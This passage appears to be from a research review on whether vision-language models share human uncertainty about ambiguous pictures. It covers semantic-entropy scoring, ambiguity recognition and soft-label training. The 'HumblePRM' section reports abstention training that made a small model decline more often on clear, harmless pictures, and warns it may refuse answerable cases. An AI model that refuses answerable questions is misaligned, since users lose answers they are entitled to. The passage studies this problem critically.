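The faces are closer to real borderline cases, and on these the classifiers agreed with each other more often when people did. They were unanimous on 81% of the faces where people agreed and 46% of those where people didn't. Singh and Pakrashi suggest that training labels may explain part of the difference between the face and object results, since only the face labels came from a majority vote of several people.

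Vision-language models can also be sure of themselves when they shouldn't be. One common way to measure their uncertainty is to ask the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, found that models often repeat one wrong answer about an unclear picture, so this method finds no uncertainty. They added slight random noise to the picture ten times, collected an answer each time, and grouped answers with the same meaning. The uncertainty score is

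$$u = \sum_{k \neq k'} w_k w_{k'}\, d(p_k, p_{k'})$$

where $w_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$ and $d$ is the distance in meaning between typical answers from two groups. If all ten answers are "pouch", the score is 0. If six are "pouch", three "bag" and one "pocket", and we set every distance to 1, the score is 0.54.

Huy and colleagues measured how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones, using the probability that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one (0.5 means guessing). On everyday questions about photographs, adding noise and grouping the answers raised this probability for Qwen2.5-VL from 0.702 to 0.783. On a set of misleading pictures, it rose from 0.535 to 0.650, which is still weak. Adding noise only outside the objects mentioned in the question and answers worked nearly as well as adding it inside them (0.752 against 0.791), so part of the score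 may reflect general instability.

Their target also differs from human disagreement, since the score only has to predict whether an answer matches the answer key. In their leading example, the correct answer is "bag", so the model's answer, "pouch", counts as an error. But many people might call the same object a pouch, which would make the model's consistent answer one of several acceptable names.

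Models recognise ambiguity better when it comes from the wording than when it comes from the picture. In *Seeing Isn't Resolving* (2026), two general models recognised at least 93% of instructions that were ambiguous because of a pronoun or a missing word, but only 33% and 40% of those that were ambiguous because the picture contained several similar objects. Another model scored 100% on both kinds by labelling every instruction ambiguous, so recognition rates need a check on clear cases.

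### Training models to abstain

In *HumblePRM*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) tried to teach models to avoid giving a firm answer when a picture doesn't support one. Their training pictures include unlabelled capsules that could be vitamins or illegal drugs. A second model rewarded the main model separately for describing the picture accurately and for judging whether the description justified a firm answer. For comparison, they trained another copy with a reward only for the final response.

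One test used 931 questions about ambiguous pictures and counted a response as correct only if the model declined to answer because of the ambiguity. Training with separate rewards raised the score of Qwen 3.5 2B, a small model, from 48.7% to 61.6%, while rewarding only the final response left it at 48.3%. Accuracy on clear pictures rose from 47% to about 54% with either method. A second model, Gemma 4 E4B, improved less, from 59.0% to 63.6%.

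A model could raise its score by declining more often in general, so Reddy and colleagues also counted how often it declined on clear, harmless pictures, using a different scoring rule.

| Qwen 3.5 2B | Abstained on unclear pictures | Abstained on clear, harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.8% | 0.3% |
| Reward for the final response | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| Separate rewards | 91.1% | 4.8% |

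With separate rewards, the model therefore learned to discriminate better as well as to decline more often. The size of the gain is very uncertain, because for the same unclear pictures it was 13 points under the first scoring rule and 69 under the second.

A picture counted as ambiguous only if three leading AI models all labeled it that way. No people were involved in the labeling, and one of the models, GPT-5.4, also scored the responses. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The results show that a small model can learn to hesitate over pictures that larger models label ambiguous, but people may hesitate over different ones.

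The training also covers only one source of disagreement, which is missing information. The capsules contain something definite that the photograph doesn't show, so declining is the right response. A model trained this way might also wrongly decline to classify a clearly photographed vessel between a cup and a bowl, where no further information would settle the question.

### Whether language brings models closer to people

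Correlations with human judgments ranged from 0.24 to 0.55 for classifiers without language and from 0.22 to 0.54 for LLaVA-OneVision's probabilities in VAQUUM. These similar ranges are not evidence that language makes no difference, because the studies compared different things. Singh and Pakrashi compared a classifier's uncertainty with how much people disagreed, while Wong and colleagues compared the probability of a statement with people's average rating of it. A direct test would give both kinds of model the same borderline pictures and compare their answers with those of several dozen people per picture.

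Which side of a boundary a model chooses depends partly on its language component. Gomez-Villa and colleagues compared versions of InternVL with the same image encoder but language components of different sizes, and found that the versions used colour names noticeably differently. The different preferences on two-way pictures also support this. These results don't show that the language component brings the model's choices closer to people's.

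Language does not explain all of the definiteness, because the classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested also switched more sharply than people did. Training on one label per picture is a likelier cause. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) compared models trained on the full spread of people's labels with models trained on a single label. On three datasets, one of them made up of images, the models trained on the full spread diverged from people's answers by 32% less on average and were no less accurate. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) found that classifiers of handwritten digits were uncertain about the same cases as people when trained on the spread of human labels, but not when trained on artificial spreads.

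Captions written by many people contain a rough version of such spreads in judgment, so on the reduction view a model's answers should divide as people's do. The LLaVA models' probabilities for "many" partly fit this prediction. Their ratings from 0 to 100 better fit the relocation view, which predicts confident answers. Language therefore seems to make the probabilities behind these models' answers somewhat more like people's judgments, but much of that gradation disappears when a user asks for a rating or a choice. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters released between 2023 and 2025, and none of these comparisons with people includes a leading system from 2026.
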